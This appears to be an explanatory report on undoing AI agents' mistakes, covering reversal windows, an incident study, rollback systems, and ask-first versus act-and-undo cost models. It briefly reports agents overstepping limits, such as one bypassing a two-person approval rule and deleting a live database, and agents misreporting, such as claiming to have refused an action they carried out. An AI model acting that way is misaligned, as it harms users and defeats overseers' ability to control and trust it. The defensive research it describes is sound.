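Harm that has already happened appears on neither side of the inequality, because the user can no longer avoid it. The reversal window is the period when the inequality holds.

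Suppose an agent books the wrong hotel room for £200. Cancelling would take £10 worth of the user's time. The hotel gives a full refund on the first day, half until a week before the stay, and nothing after that.

| When the user cancels | Refund | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| First day | £200 | £10 |
| Later, up to a week before | £100 | £110 |
| In the last week | £0 | £210 |

If the room is in the wrong city and worth nothing to the user, keeping it loses £200, so cancelling is worthwhile until a week before the stay. If the room is worse than expected but still worth £120, keeping it loses only £80, and cancelling is worthwhile only on the first day. The hotel's rules are the same in both cases, so how long cancelling remains worthwhile also depends on how bad the mistake was.

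The PocketOS deletion turned out to be largely reversible, since Railway apparently restored all the data. But restoring the data couldn't undo the disruption to Crane's customers that Saturday. The same recovery would have been far more valuable with only a short delay.

This makes it difficult to label actions in advance. Magentic-UI, which classes actions as always, possibly or never irreversible, would have had to class "delete a volume" as possibly irreversible. At Railway, whether the deletion could be undone depended on whether the command came through the website or the API, and on what backups the company held.

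### Evidence from 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues collected the broadest set of such cases. They searched the 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents for cases involving agents. After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the linked news reports and kept 695. They excluded cases with no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure in the interaction between an agent and people.

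Two researchers described what went wrong in 200 of these incidents, chosen at random, and grouped the descriptions into types. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, the team had 12 types of failure, and one incident could belong to several. The two researchers then coded 139 incidents separately to test their consistency. Their agreement on the types of failure ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

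The agent had low autonomy in 453 incidents, meaning that the user was involved in each contribution it made. It had high autonomy in 242 incidents, meaning that it took the lead while the user delegated, approved or observed. Five of the 12 types directly concern stopping or undoing an action.

| Type of failure | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error before it has further effects | 152 | 114 | 38 |
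| The user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| The failure is visible, but too late to prevent its effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Affected users have no effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |

Lack of time to intervene was mostly a problem at high autonomy, which accounted for 54 of the 60 cases. The deletion at PocketOS fits this pattern, since it took nine seconds and no person could have reacted quickly enough. Failures of repair were split almost evenly between low and high autonomy, but the problem was usually something the system had produced at low autonomy and something the agent had done at high autonomy. In one low-autonomy case, Microsoft Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and a correction lasted only three days.

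Wang and colleagues stress that these counts describe published reports, not how often agents fail in use. Successful repairs are especially likely to be left out, because a mistake that a user undoes within a minute rarely makes the news. The collection therefore cannot show how often reversal works. It is also incomplete. A check of 280 records that the search had passed over found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 in all. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so some of the contrast may come from changes in the products or in what journalists report.

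Wang and colleagues conclude that users lack controls between full delegation and shutdown. Users need to be able to limit an agent before it starts, stop it while it works and reverse its actions afterwards, but the available controls are often all or nothing. When Figma's design tool kept reproducing Apple's Weather app, the company switched off the whole feature.

Typed instructions are a weak substitute for a real barrier, since an agent can lose them, as OpenClaw did, or act against them, as Replit's agent did. A real barrier can also fail if the agent inherits a person's permissions. Amazon's coding agent Kiro received an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

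This conclusion describes what went wrong in these cases, but some products had intermediate controls that the agents avoided. Railway's website already delayed deletions. Crane, whose access token covered his whole account, writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's access and gave no warning. Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to one project or even one environment, though the option was not obvious. Whoever is right, a token that worked only in the test environment would have kept the agent away from the live database, however badly it misread its task.

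## How software lets a user undo an agent's actions

Most ways of undoing an agent's work need preparation before the agent acts. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a builder's invoice for £140, and the agent misreads the amount as £410. It enters £410 in a budget file, records the payment in an accounts database, emails the builder to say the money is coming, and sends it. The user notices an hour later.

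### Four mechanisms

To use a checkpoint, the software copies the budget file before the agent edits it. To undo the edits, it writes the copy over the current version. This restores the file exactly if nobody else has changed it. The same method works on the database, but it also removes anything colleagues entered during that hour. A checkpoint has no effect on the email or the money.

Restoring a checkpoint can even lead an agent to pay an invoice twice. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from its effects on the outside world, which software can reverse only in part. If the software restores both the database and the context to a point before a payment, the accounts show the invoice as unpaid and the agent has no record of paying it. One safeguard is an idempotency key, a unique label on a payment request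 that lets the bank ignore a repeat. The software has to keep the key outside the checkpoint, or it will create a new key after the restore and the bank will treat the repeat as a new payment.

An inverse log records each action together with another action that reverses it. To undo several steps, the software runs the inverses starting with the most recent. Some inverses need the old value, so the software can reverse "set the amount to £410" only if the log contains the previous amount. Reversing an addition doesn't require the old value, because the software can subtract what was added. Suppose the accounts show total spending of £2,000, the agent adds £410, and a colleague then adds £50. Subtracting £410 leaves the correct total of £2,050, while restoring the old total would lose the colleague's £50.

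An action's inverse can also leave traces. In one test in *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) created a table in a small database and then deleted it. The deletion left behind an empty internal table that the database had added to number the rows.

Compensation offsets a step with a new action. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) developed it for databases in *Sagas*. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each a compensating operation. If steps T₁, T₂ and T₃ succeed and T₄ fails, the software runs the compensating steps C₃, C₂ and C₁. In the invoice task, the agent could send the builder a correction and ask for £270 back. The builder has to cooperate, so the compensation can fail even though the payment went through.

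The software can also delay a step. The email might wait in an outbox for two hours, and the payment until the next morning. If the user cancels in time, there is nothing to compensate. However, correct emails and payments are delayed too, and a late payment may incur a fee. Delay is also unsuitable when the agent needs the result at once, such as a booking number it receives only after paying.

| Step | What works | What remains |
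|---|---|---|
| Edit the file | A checkpoint, if nobody has edited the file since | Nothing in the file, though people may have read the wrong figure |
| Update the database | An inverse update | Colleagues' later entries, and any reports that already used the wrong figure |
| Send the email | Delay, or a correction once it has gone | Nothing if the user cancels in time, otherwise two emails |
| Pay the bill | Delay, or a refund once the money has gone | Nothing if the user cancels in time, otherwise a wait for the £270 and perhaps bank charges |

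### When later steps depend on the mistake

Suppose the agent entered the £410 in step 3 of a 20-step task. It used the figure to calculate the month's spending in step 7, put the total in a report in step 12, and sent the report to an accountant in step 15. The other 14 steps after step 3 have nothing to do with the invoice.

Correcting only step 3 would leave the report wrong. The software could discard everything from step 3 onwards, which is simple but wastes 14 good steps. It could replay the three steps that depend on the mistake, or ask the user what to do about them. Asking is most useful for step 15, because the user can better judge whether the accountant needs a second report.

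To replay the right steps, the software must know which ones depend on step 3. Cordon, a system for managing agents' actions (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), counts a later step as dependent if earlier information influenced its content, its destination or the decision to take it, directly or through other steps. Cordon labels each result a tool returns and records where the agent uses it, so it can connect the accountant's report to the invoice even if the report never mentions £410.

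Finding which later steps depend on step 3 is harder with a language model than with a spreadsheet, because anything in the model's context might have influenced what it did next. If the software counts everything the model has read, it will mark almost every later step as dependent on step 3, but if it counts only explicit uses, it will miss some dependencies.

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email store designed to let the people who run mail servers undo a mistake without losing later work. Suppose an administrator installs a faulty filter that deletes legitimate mail, and notices a day later. Restoring the previous day's backup would remove the filter, but also everything users had received or filed since.

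Their system instead rewinds the server to a time before the mistake, lets the administrator repair the filter, and then replays the day's activity on the repaired server. The log contains requests, such as "deliver this message" or "move it to this folder", so replaying them can produce different results. The lost messages now arrive, but a message that somebody has already read may disappear or turn up elsewhere, and the system has to explain the change to that user.

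Replay is harder for an agent. If the software repeats the agent's recorded commands, step 7 may add £410 again, because the agent wrote that figure into the command. If the model redoes every step, it may change the 14 that were fine. A sensible compromise is to keep the unrelated steps, have the agent redo the dependent ones, and check with the user before repeating any email or payment.

Other people's changes cause the same difficulty within a single file. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit in 48 small tests. The first restored the whole file, which erased any later work. The second restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the original, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's changes. It succeeded when the later work was in a separate paragraph, but left the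 decision open when the two edits overlapped. The files were artificial and nobody edited them during the recovery, but the tests show why a file that matches its original state is a poor measure of a successful undo. In a similar database test, deleting the agent's table made the database match its starting state but also destroyed a row that someone had added.

### GoEX and checking after the action

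Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for letting language-model agents act first and having people check the result. They argue that an outcome is often easier to judge than a proposed action, especially if the proposal is code. Their software, GoEX, pairs actions with undo actions when it can and otherwise limits the agent's access.

For requests to online services, GoEX looks up the undo action in a table. If the table has none, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong the first time, but even one failed undo could be unacceptable for a payment. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions with a known undo action.

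GoEX gives users two ways to undo a change to a database. In the first, the change takes effect immediately and a language model writes a command to reverse it. Other people can carry on working, but the command may be wrong. In the second, GoEX keeps the database transaction open until the user accepts or cancels the change. The database guarantees the reversal if the user cancels, but work is slower and other people may have to wait. For files, GoEX offers a similar choice between a model-written command and Git, a program that stores earlier versions of a folder.

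GoEX can try out a model-written inverse in an isolated environment before relying on it. The model also writes the miniature database for this trial, or the test that compares the files, so a model that has misunderstood the action could make the same error in both the inverse and the test.

Patil and colleagues don't consider email reversible, and suggest limiting the damage, for example by letting the agent read messages but not send them. Yet their examples of undo include deleting a sent Slack message, which someone may already have read. The paper describes a design and reports no experiment on how often its undo actions work.

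### Undoing failed repairs

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that undo can help an agent finish its task. It describes a system built to repair faults in cloud services, where a failed repair can leave the service worse off than the original fault did. One agent detects the fault, one diagnoses it, one attempts the repair, and one undoes repairs that fail.

STRATUS first records the state of the service and scores the fault's severity as a weighted sum of alerts, breaches of service agreements and lost capacity. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the software adds each change to a stack. If the service has crashed or the severity is higher than before, the undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the most recent. In one example, severity rises from 15 to 22 during an upgrade but ends at 11, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, faulty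 software raises the severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS undoes the changes, which returns the severity to 15.

The researchers tested three versions on the same 13 problems, all with the language model GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 | 812 s |
| Try another without undoing the first | 3 | 1,222 s |
| Make one attempt | 2 | 73 s |

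Extra attempts alone added one success, so most of the benefit came from starting each attempt in a clean state. Thirteen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but nine against three is a large difference. The results on a second benchmark are less convincing. STRATUS solved 9 of the 18 problems, but in eight problems it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected components, and real faults often survive a restart.

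Chen and colleagues also prove that a completed attempt never leaves the service worse than before. STRATUS keeps a repair only if severity has not risen, and otherwise restores the earlier state. The proof assumes that every undo works perfectly and that only one agent changes the service at a time. To make the first assumption more realistic, STRATUS blocks actions that have no inverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup area instead of deleting it. The proof does not cover harm during the attempt. Customers may well notice when severity reaches 30, even if it returns to 15 a few minutes later.

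### Treating a whole task as one transaction

In a database, a transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to an agent's task. The changes become final only if the task meets its conditions. Otherwise, the software rolls them back or takes further action to offset them.

Cordon does this with a shadow copy and an outbox. The agent edits the shadow copy and can read its changes there, while the real files stay unchanged. Emails, payments and other external actions wait in the outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the whole task, applies the file changes if they pass, and releases the approved actions. If the user spots the £410 before then, the builder never hears of it. But an agent that needs the builder's reply to continue would have to finish one transaction and begin another.

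Checking the whole task can expose harmful combinations of steps that look harmless individually. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log, and post the summary in a chat channel. In the Cordon study, Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all 45, their adaptations of existing defences prevented 14, and Cordon prevented all 45. The researchers designed these workflows around the risks that Cordon addresses, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. Cordon cannot recall an email it has released or roll back changes made by tools it cannot observe.

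### What file checkpoints miss

Coding agents often work in folders that Git manages, so a user can try to undo an agent's changes by restoring Git's last saved version. Chen and colleagues compared Cordon with three Git-based methods in 15 trials based on five failed tasks. After each rollback, they counted the remaining differences and tested whether the work could continue.

| Method | Remaining differences (median) | Work could continue |
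|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The restore and reset commands left behind new files that Git was not tracking. The clean command deletes such files, which is risky if the user created some of them. The clean command also did not help in the task where the agent had changed a file's permissions, because Git does not fully record permissions. Waghmare and Sufi also found that when an agent saved its work partway through merging two versions of a project, the documented command for undoing this did not restore the record that a merge was in progress.

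What a checkpoint can restore depends on when the software makes it and what it includes. If a coding agent saves a file only when its own editing tool is about to change that file, a shell command (an instruction to the operating system) can delete a folder without triggering a save. Copying the whole project before each command would make that folder recoverable, but it would not have protected the files that the Greek photographer kept elsewhere on the drive his agent erased. A local copy also doesn't cover a database or mailbox run by another company. One user may therefore recover everything while another user of the same model recovers nothing. Wang and colleagues conclude from their incidents that what a person can undo depends on how an agent is deployed as well as on its model.

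Few research systems offer any rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

### Recognising irreversible actions in advance

Before software can refuse or delay an irreversible action, it has to recognise one. Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to label 536 tools in advance, sorting them into five classes, from tools that only read information to those whose effects nobody can reverse. An unknown tool goes into the most cautious class. They compared their labels with the hints that developers attach to tools under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. These hints can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but they cannot express a compensating action. When the researchers translated the hints into their five classes, 118 of 481 tools received a different label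 from the one the researchers had given them.

That result does not show which label was right. One of the two authors then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. The new ratings matched the original labels for only 75 of 148 tools and were more cautious for 67. Some disagreements were about whether an outsider might have seen the change or who could restore the earlier state, which both depend on where the tool runs.

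*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has software search for a way to reverse or compensate for each action before the agent takes it. A person first writes rules about which actions reverse or compensate for others. An action with an exact inverse scores w, the rule-writer's confidence in that inverse on a scale from 0 to 1. An action with a compensating action scores w(1 − l), where l is a weight for the loss that remains, such as a cancellation fee. An action with neither scores 0. POLAR gives a sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step and blocks the sequence if that score is below 0.8. For example, at a confidence of 0.95, POLAR allows an action with a loss weight of 0.1, which scores 0.855, but blocks one with a loss weight of 0.2, which scores 0.76.

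Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. On the airline tasks, it raised the average scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18, where 1 is complete success. The two stronger models did worse with POLAR, and scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. One of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the retail tasks. Customers sometimes want an irreversible action, so a rule that blocks all such actions will probably block some correct ones. The researchers also point out that task scores do not measure how much harm the system prevented.

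Some agents act differently depending on whether an action is reversible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents on requests that turned out to match more than one record. In one version of the test, four of them went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible than when it was irreversible. Going ahead could be sensible if the agents told their users that more than one record matched, since the users could then undo a wrong guess. But in another version, 11 of the 12 agents that acted disclosed this in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

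An agent can also disclose a problem too late. When the cancellation was irreversible, the model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the second match in 63 per cent of the runs in which it acted, but only after cancelling. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that agents sometimes carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. A user who believed that claim would have no reason to look for damage.

Earlier researchers trained agents to learn from experience which actions can be reversed. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a program to look at two observations from an agent's past and predict which came first. The program can do little better than guess when the observations show a door open and a door shut, but it can almost always tell when they show a whole vase and a broken one. If the program finds that two situations nearly always occur in the same order, it treats an action that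 leads from the first to the second as probably irreversible, and the agent can avoid it.

This method needs no handwritten rules, but it detects actions that people or agents rarely reverse, which can differ from actions they cannot reverse. If nobody in the data ever restored an email from the trash, deleting one would look permanent. The program also has to learn from examples of irreversible actions, so for payments and emails a developer would want to use simulations or past records instead of letting the agent experiment on a real account.

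## Asking first or acting and allowing reversal

If a user can undo an agent's action, the agent can act at once and leave the user to correct any mistake. Or it can ask first, which prevents some mistakes but takes up the user's time before every action, including those the agent would have got right. Which approach is better depends on how often the agent is wrong, how much harm a mistake does, and whether the user notices it in time to undo it.

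### Three arrangements compared

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers and costs in arbitrary units:

- p is the agent's error rate (0.1).
- L is the harm a mistake does if nobody reverses it (100).
- d is the chance that the user notices a mistake in time to reverse it (0.9).
- r is the cost of a reversal, including any harm it leaves behind (10).
- m is the cost of reviewing an action afterwards (1).
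- c is the cost of asking, which covers interruption and waiting (3).
- q is the error rate that remains after asking (0.02).

| Arrangement | Expected cost per action | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Act with no undo | pL | 10 |
| Act with an undo | p[dr + (1 − d)L] + m | 2.9 |
| Ask first | c + qL | 5 |

Over 100 actions, the agent makes 10 mistakes. With an undo, the user loses 100 units to reviewing everything, 90 to reversing nine of the mistakes, and 100 to the one they miss, a total of 290. If the agent asks every time, the user loses 300 to the questions and 200 to the two mistakes that still happen, a total of 500.

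The result changes if the user is less attentive. With the other numbers fixed, acting with an undo costs 11 − 9d, which equals the cost of asking when d is two thirds, and asking costs less when d is below that. A user who never checks avoids the cost of reviewing but bears the full expected cost of 10, as if there were no undo button. A user who checks only some actions, and catches 90 per cent of the mistakes in those, has to check more than about 70 per cent of all actions for acting with an undo to cost less than asking.

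In general, acting with an undo is cheaper than asking if

d > [(p − q)L + m − c] / [p(L − r)]

Expensive questions lower this threshold, and expensive reviews or reversals raise it. It also falls if asking prevents few mistakes.

### Mistakes that are hard to see or slow to surface

If the user notices only half of the mistakes in the result, acting with an undo costs 6.5 and asking looks better. But this assumes that the user would still catch 80 per cent of mistakes when asked, and a mistake that is hard to see in the result may be just as hard to see in the proposal. If the user would catch only 40 per cent when asked, q rises to 0.06, asking costs 9, and acting with an undo is better again.

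Patil and colleagues argued that people judge outcomes more easily than proposed actions. That is plausible for a chart or a web page, but not for a deleted email, which leaves nothing to look at. Mirsky and colleagues point out that asking fails if the person has too little context, time or expertise to judge the request. If the user approves everything, the error rate stays at 0.1 and asking results in a loss of 13, more than acting with no undo.

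Software can notice some mistakes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tests lightweight monitors that learn what healthy runs look like and raise an alarm when a run departs from that pattern. On 2,823 runs, mostly by small models, they detected 71 per cent of failures when allowed a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If d were 0.71 in the example, acting with an undo would cost 4.6, slightly less than asking. However, some alarms might come too late for a reversal, and a run that pays the wrong person could look healthy.

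A reversal can also cost more when the user notices the mistake late. Kaffes warns in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that people may take hours or days to notice an agent's error. Suppose the user still catches 90 per cent of the mistakes, but a reversal costs 10 at first and the cost doubles every day. If the user notices after one day, the reversal costs 20 and the arrangement costs 3.8 per action. After two days, the reversal costs 40 and the arrangement costs 5.6, so asking first would have been better.

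### Large actions and batches of small ones

Asking first is not always better when the stakes are large. The table below varies the harm, sets the loss from a reversal at a tenth of that harm, and keeps the other numbers fixed. It also includes an arrangement in which the agent asks first and the user can still reverse the result.

| Harm of a mistake | Act with no undo | Act with an undo | Ask first | Ask first, with an undo | Detection needed for an undo to beat asking |
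|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | None |
| 100 | 10 | 2.9 | 5 | 4.4 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 23 | 7.8 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 191 | 203 | 42 | 89% |

At a harm of 10, the agent should simply act, because even reviewing the action is more trouble than it saves. As the harm grows, the effort of asking and reviewing becomes trivial by comparison, and the choice depends almost entirely on which arrangement lets fewer mistakes through. Undo therefore remains the better choice only if the user watches more closely.

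For large actions, asking first and also allowing an undo works much better than doing either alone. The table probably overstates this advantage, because it assumes that missing a mistake once doesn't make users less likely to notice it later. Even so, an agent about to move a company's database has good reason both to ask and to keep a copy.

Many small actions need different treatment from one large one. Suppose an agent files 100 emails, and harm and the user's effort are measured in the same units. Each misfiled email does 1 unit of harm and takes 0.1 units of effort to put back. The total loss is 10 if the agent acts with no undo, 302 if it asks about every email, and about 102 if the user reviews each one separately. If the user can skim the folders once with 5 units of effort and still catch 90 per cent of the mistakes, the total is 6.9.

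This assumes the mistakes are independent. If the agent has misunderstood which emails count as old, it may misfile all 100, and the batch is effectively a single large action. One question about the meaning of "old" would cost only 3 and could prevent most of the harm. The user is also more likely to notice 100 missing emails than one.

### When the user is often away

Both arrangements can work less well when the user is away. Suppose she is away half the time, and waiting for her answer adds a loss of 10 to each question sent while she is gone. Asking first then has an average loss of 10 per action. Acting with an undo has an average loss of 6.45 if the reversal window closes before she returns, because she can review only half the actions. If the window stays open until she is back, the average loss is still only 2.9.

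A short wait can reverse this result. If the wait adds only 1, asking totals 5.5, which is less than the total for acting with an undo that expires too soon. A designer whose users are often away should therefore compare how much waiting adds with how long the reversal window lasts. Extending the window may help more than sending extra reminders.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a more general argument for choices that people can undo. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) study decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. Development can't be undone, but people may later learn more about what the area is worth. A planner who ignores that future information will develop too readily, even if indifferent to risk. Preserving the area has an additional benefit,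 called option value, because the planner can still choose to develop it later.

The same reasoning applies to a hotel booking. Suppose an agent can book a non-refundable room for £100 or a refundable one for £120. The room is worth £200 to the user if a conference goes ahead and nothing if it doesn't. There is a 40 per cent chance that the organisers will cancel it, and they will announce their decision before the refund deadline.

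Non-refundable: 0.6 × £200 − £100 = £20

Refundable: 0.6 × (£200 − £120) = £48

The refundable room is the better choice by £28, although it costs £20 more and the conference will probably go ahead.

The argument holds only if the outcome is uncertain, information about it arrives while the choice is still open, that information could change the decision, and somebody notices it and acts on it. If the organisers announce their decision after the refund deadline, the refundable room has an expected value of £0, £20 less than the other room. The result is the same if the announcement comes in time but neither the user nor the agent reads it. Option value therefore depends on attention, as the value of an undo button does.

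Keeping a choice open can also cost too much. With a 40 per cent chance of cancellation, the refundable room is worth booking only if it costs less than about £167. If the chance is 10 per cent, the limit falls to about £111, and the agent should take the non-refundable room.

Waiting for permission isn't always the more reversible choice, because delay can have irreversible effects too. If an attacker is copying customer records from a server, an agent that waits for permission to disconnect it may allow a leak that nobody can undo. Reconnecting the server later might take only minutes, so acting is the more reversible choice. In other cases, neither choice is fully reversible. Booking the last room at a non-refundable rate commits the money, while waiting may lose the room, so the better choice depends on how likely each loss is and how much it would matter.

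The two 1974 papers also assume that the information arrives regardless of what the planner does, but sometimes only acting produces it. A user may not know whether she likes a new way of organising her files until the agent has tried it on ten of them. In that case, a small trial that she can undo is more useful than waiting.

### Published rules on stakes and reversibility

Several organisations have published rules that sort agents' actions by how much harm they could do and how easily somebody could reverse them. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from September 2025, uses these two factors and adds a third, the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions has greater affordances than one that follows a fixed procedure. The need for automated monitoring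 that can halt the agent or call in a person increases with the stakes, the difficulty of reversal and the agent's affordances.

It makes sense to recommend the most monitoring for irreversible actions because monitoring can stop an action before it takes effect, as well as detect mistakes afterwards. In the cost model, detecting a mistake afterwards is worthless if nobody can reverse it. A mistaken bank transfer therefore has to be flagged before the money leaves, while a bad change to a draft can be flagged an hour later.

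The report's examples also show that such sorting can be crude. Partnership on AI lists deleting data as irreversible and acting through another company's API as reversible, though it says the latter may be conditional. The PocketOS agent deleted data through another company's API, so its action belongs in both groups. Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that constraints on agents work only for failures somebody has predicted, and that monitoring is for the rest. Monitoring might also catch a wrong label.

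In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) treats reversibility as one factor in how severe a failure would be. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting it booked wrongly, but an email to an outsider is harder to correct, and a sale or contract may create obligations. IMDA suggests that organisations have a person approve irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments, as well as high-stakes or unusual ones.

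If an organisation required approval for every email and payment, its agent would ask too often. In the model, when an action's failure costs only 10, asking first costs about three times as much as letting the agent act. IMDA leaves some room for acting without approval, since users can set their own limits, such as requiring approval only for purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default if the human supervisor can't be reached. This rule works well for deleting records, which can usually wait, but poorly for the server under attack. An organisation could make an exception by authorising a temporary disconnection in advance.

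IMDA suggests checking whether approval still works by tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that people approve everything without reading it or that the agent is rarely wrong, so an organisation would need to check some approved actions independently to estimate q.

The framework includes an example from Dayos, a company that automates business software. Dayos scored each type of IT request by how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

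| Type of request | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Low severity, fully reversible (60%) | Password resets, access requests | Resolves the request with the employee who made it, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| Moderate severity, partly reversible (30%) | Corrections to links between systems | Proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| High severity, hard to reverse (10%) | Security changes, live software releases | Nothing |

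Dayos reasons that errors in the first group do no lasting damage because every action in it is reversible. This is doubtful for access requests. An employee who receives too much access has little reason to complain, and the audit may not include the case, so the error is unlikely to be noticed. Withdrawing the access takes one click, but the employee still knows what they have already read, and any resulting harm can be hard to undo. The case study gives no error rates to show how often this happens.

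Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's examples, asks fewer questions by letting approvals last. Permission to edit files covers one session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for that command or project. Because the user no longer sees each use of a lasting approval, CodeBuddy asks again if a command that resembles an approved one looks suspicious.

Developers also publish rules for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) requires an agent and its user to share a clear understanding of which goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The agent asks the user to confirm the flights, hotel, transfers and a $4,000 budget together, then books everything within 24 hours, so the user is interrupted only once. OpenAI warns that frequent requests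 to confirm trivial actions could lead users to approve out of habit, which would move q back towards p.

Within the agreed limits, the agent should prefer actions that are easy to reverse, especially those it can reverse without the user's help. Before an irreversible step, it may back up the current state or do a trial run. In one example, a user asks the agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended response is to offer a list of the newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The list lets the user catch mistakes beforehand, while archiving makes mistakes easier to reverse but not easier to notice.

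In its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic says it does not want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm in the world, even if somebody asks for or approves them. This does not rule out actions that are hard to reverse but harm nobody, such as paying a correct bill. Anthropic also considers it a fault for Claude to check in more than necessary during simple tasks.

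All these developer rules depend on the model following them, but an agent can lose its instructions, as OpenClaw did. IMDA recommends enforcing approval through the surrounding software where possible. For example, an email program could refuse to empty the trash until the user confirms, even if the agent has lost its instructions.

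## Reversals that affect other people and agents

A user can reverse some actions with one click and still leave other people worse off. If an agent cancels a meeting by mistake, the organiser can put it back in the calendar, but some attendees may already have relied on the cancellation by accepting other appointments or giving up a train seat.

### Putting back a cancelled meeting

The cost of putting the meeting back depends on how many attendees have made other plans and how hard those plans are to change. If there are n attendees, each has made other plans with probability p, and changing them costs k on average, the expected cost to the attendees is n × p × k. Both p and k usually rise with time, as in this invented example:

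| Meeting put back after | p | k | Cost with 4 attendees | Cost with 12 attendees | Chance that all 4 are free | Chance that all 12 are free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 81% | 54% |
| 1 day | 50% | 4 | 8 | 24 | 6% | 0.02% |
| 1 week | 80% | 10 | 32 | 96 | 0.2% | Almost none |

A reversal becomes harder for each person over time because others also start to rely on the new plans. An attendee can easily back out of a lunch an hour after accepting the invitation, but a week later the host may have booked a table and invited someone else.

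The total burden grows in proportion to the number of attendees, but the chance that everyone is still free falls much faster. This matters for meetings that need everybody, as those in Electric Elves did. After a day, the organiser will probably have to hold the meeting without some people or find a new time, which compensates for the mistake without reversing it.

The organiser only has to click once in every row, so an agent that counts only the burden on its user will put meetings back too readily. If the original time is worth 20 to the organiser, such an agent would restore the 12-person meeting after a day, even though the attendees would lose 24.

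In the equations that Scerri and colleagues used to compare strategies, postponing a meeting causes the team a fixed, immediate loss. But the loss from reversing a decision that other people rely on starts to build when they hear of the decision, and can keep growing until the meeting.

An agent can limit how much others rely on a cancellation by marking it as provisional for a day. If 10 per cent of cancellations are mistakes, and the organiser always notices them within the day, this saves the 12 attendees an average of 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 per cancellation, or 0.2 each. The provisional period is worthwhile only if each attendee loses less than that by keeping the slot free.

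### Leveled commitment contracts

When agents make deals for different owners, they need a rule about who pays if one of them backs out. Some early systems let an agent cancel a task it had given to another agent, even if the work was half finished. That was acceptable because the agents were cooperating and did not need compensation for wasted effort. Systems for self-interested agents usually made contracts binding, which protected each side but stopped both from responding to new events.

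Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, develop an intermediate arrangement they first proposed in 1996, in which either party may withdraw from the contract by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. The size of the penalty sets the level of commitment. A penalty of zero creates no commitment, while one higher than any possible gain from leaving makes the contract binding.

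For example, suppose an agent receives a better offer that would gain it 5. If it withdraws from its existing agreement, the penalty is 3 and the other party loses 4.

| | Withdrawing agent | Other party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the better offer | +5 | −4 | +1 |
| Penalty | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Result | +2 | −1 | +1 |

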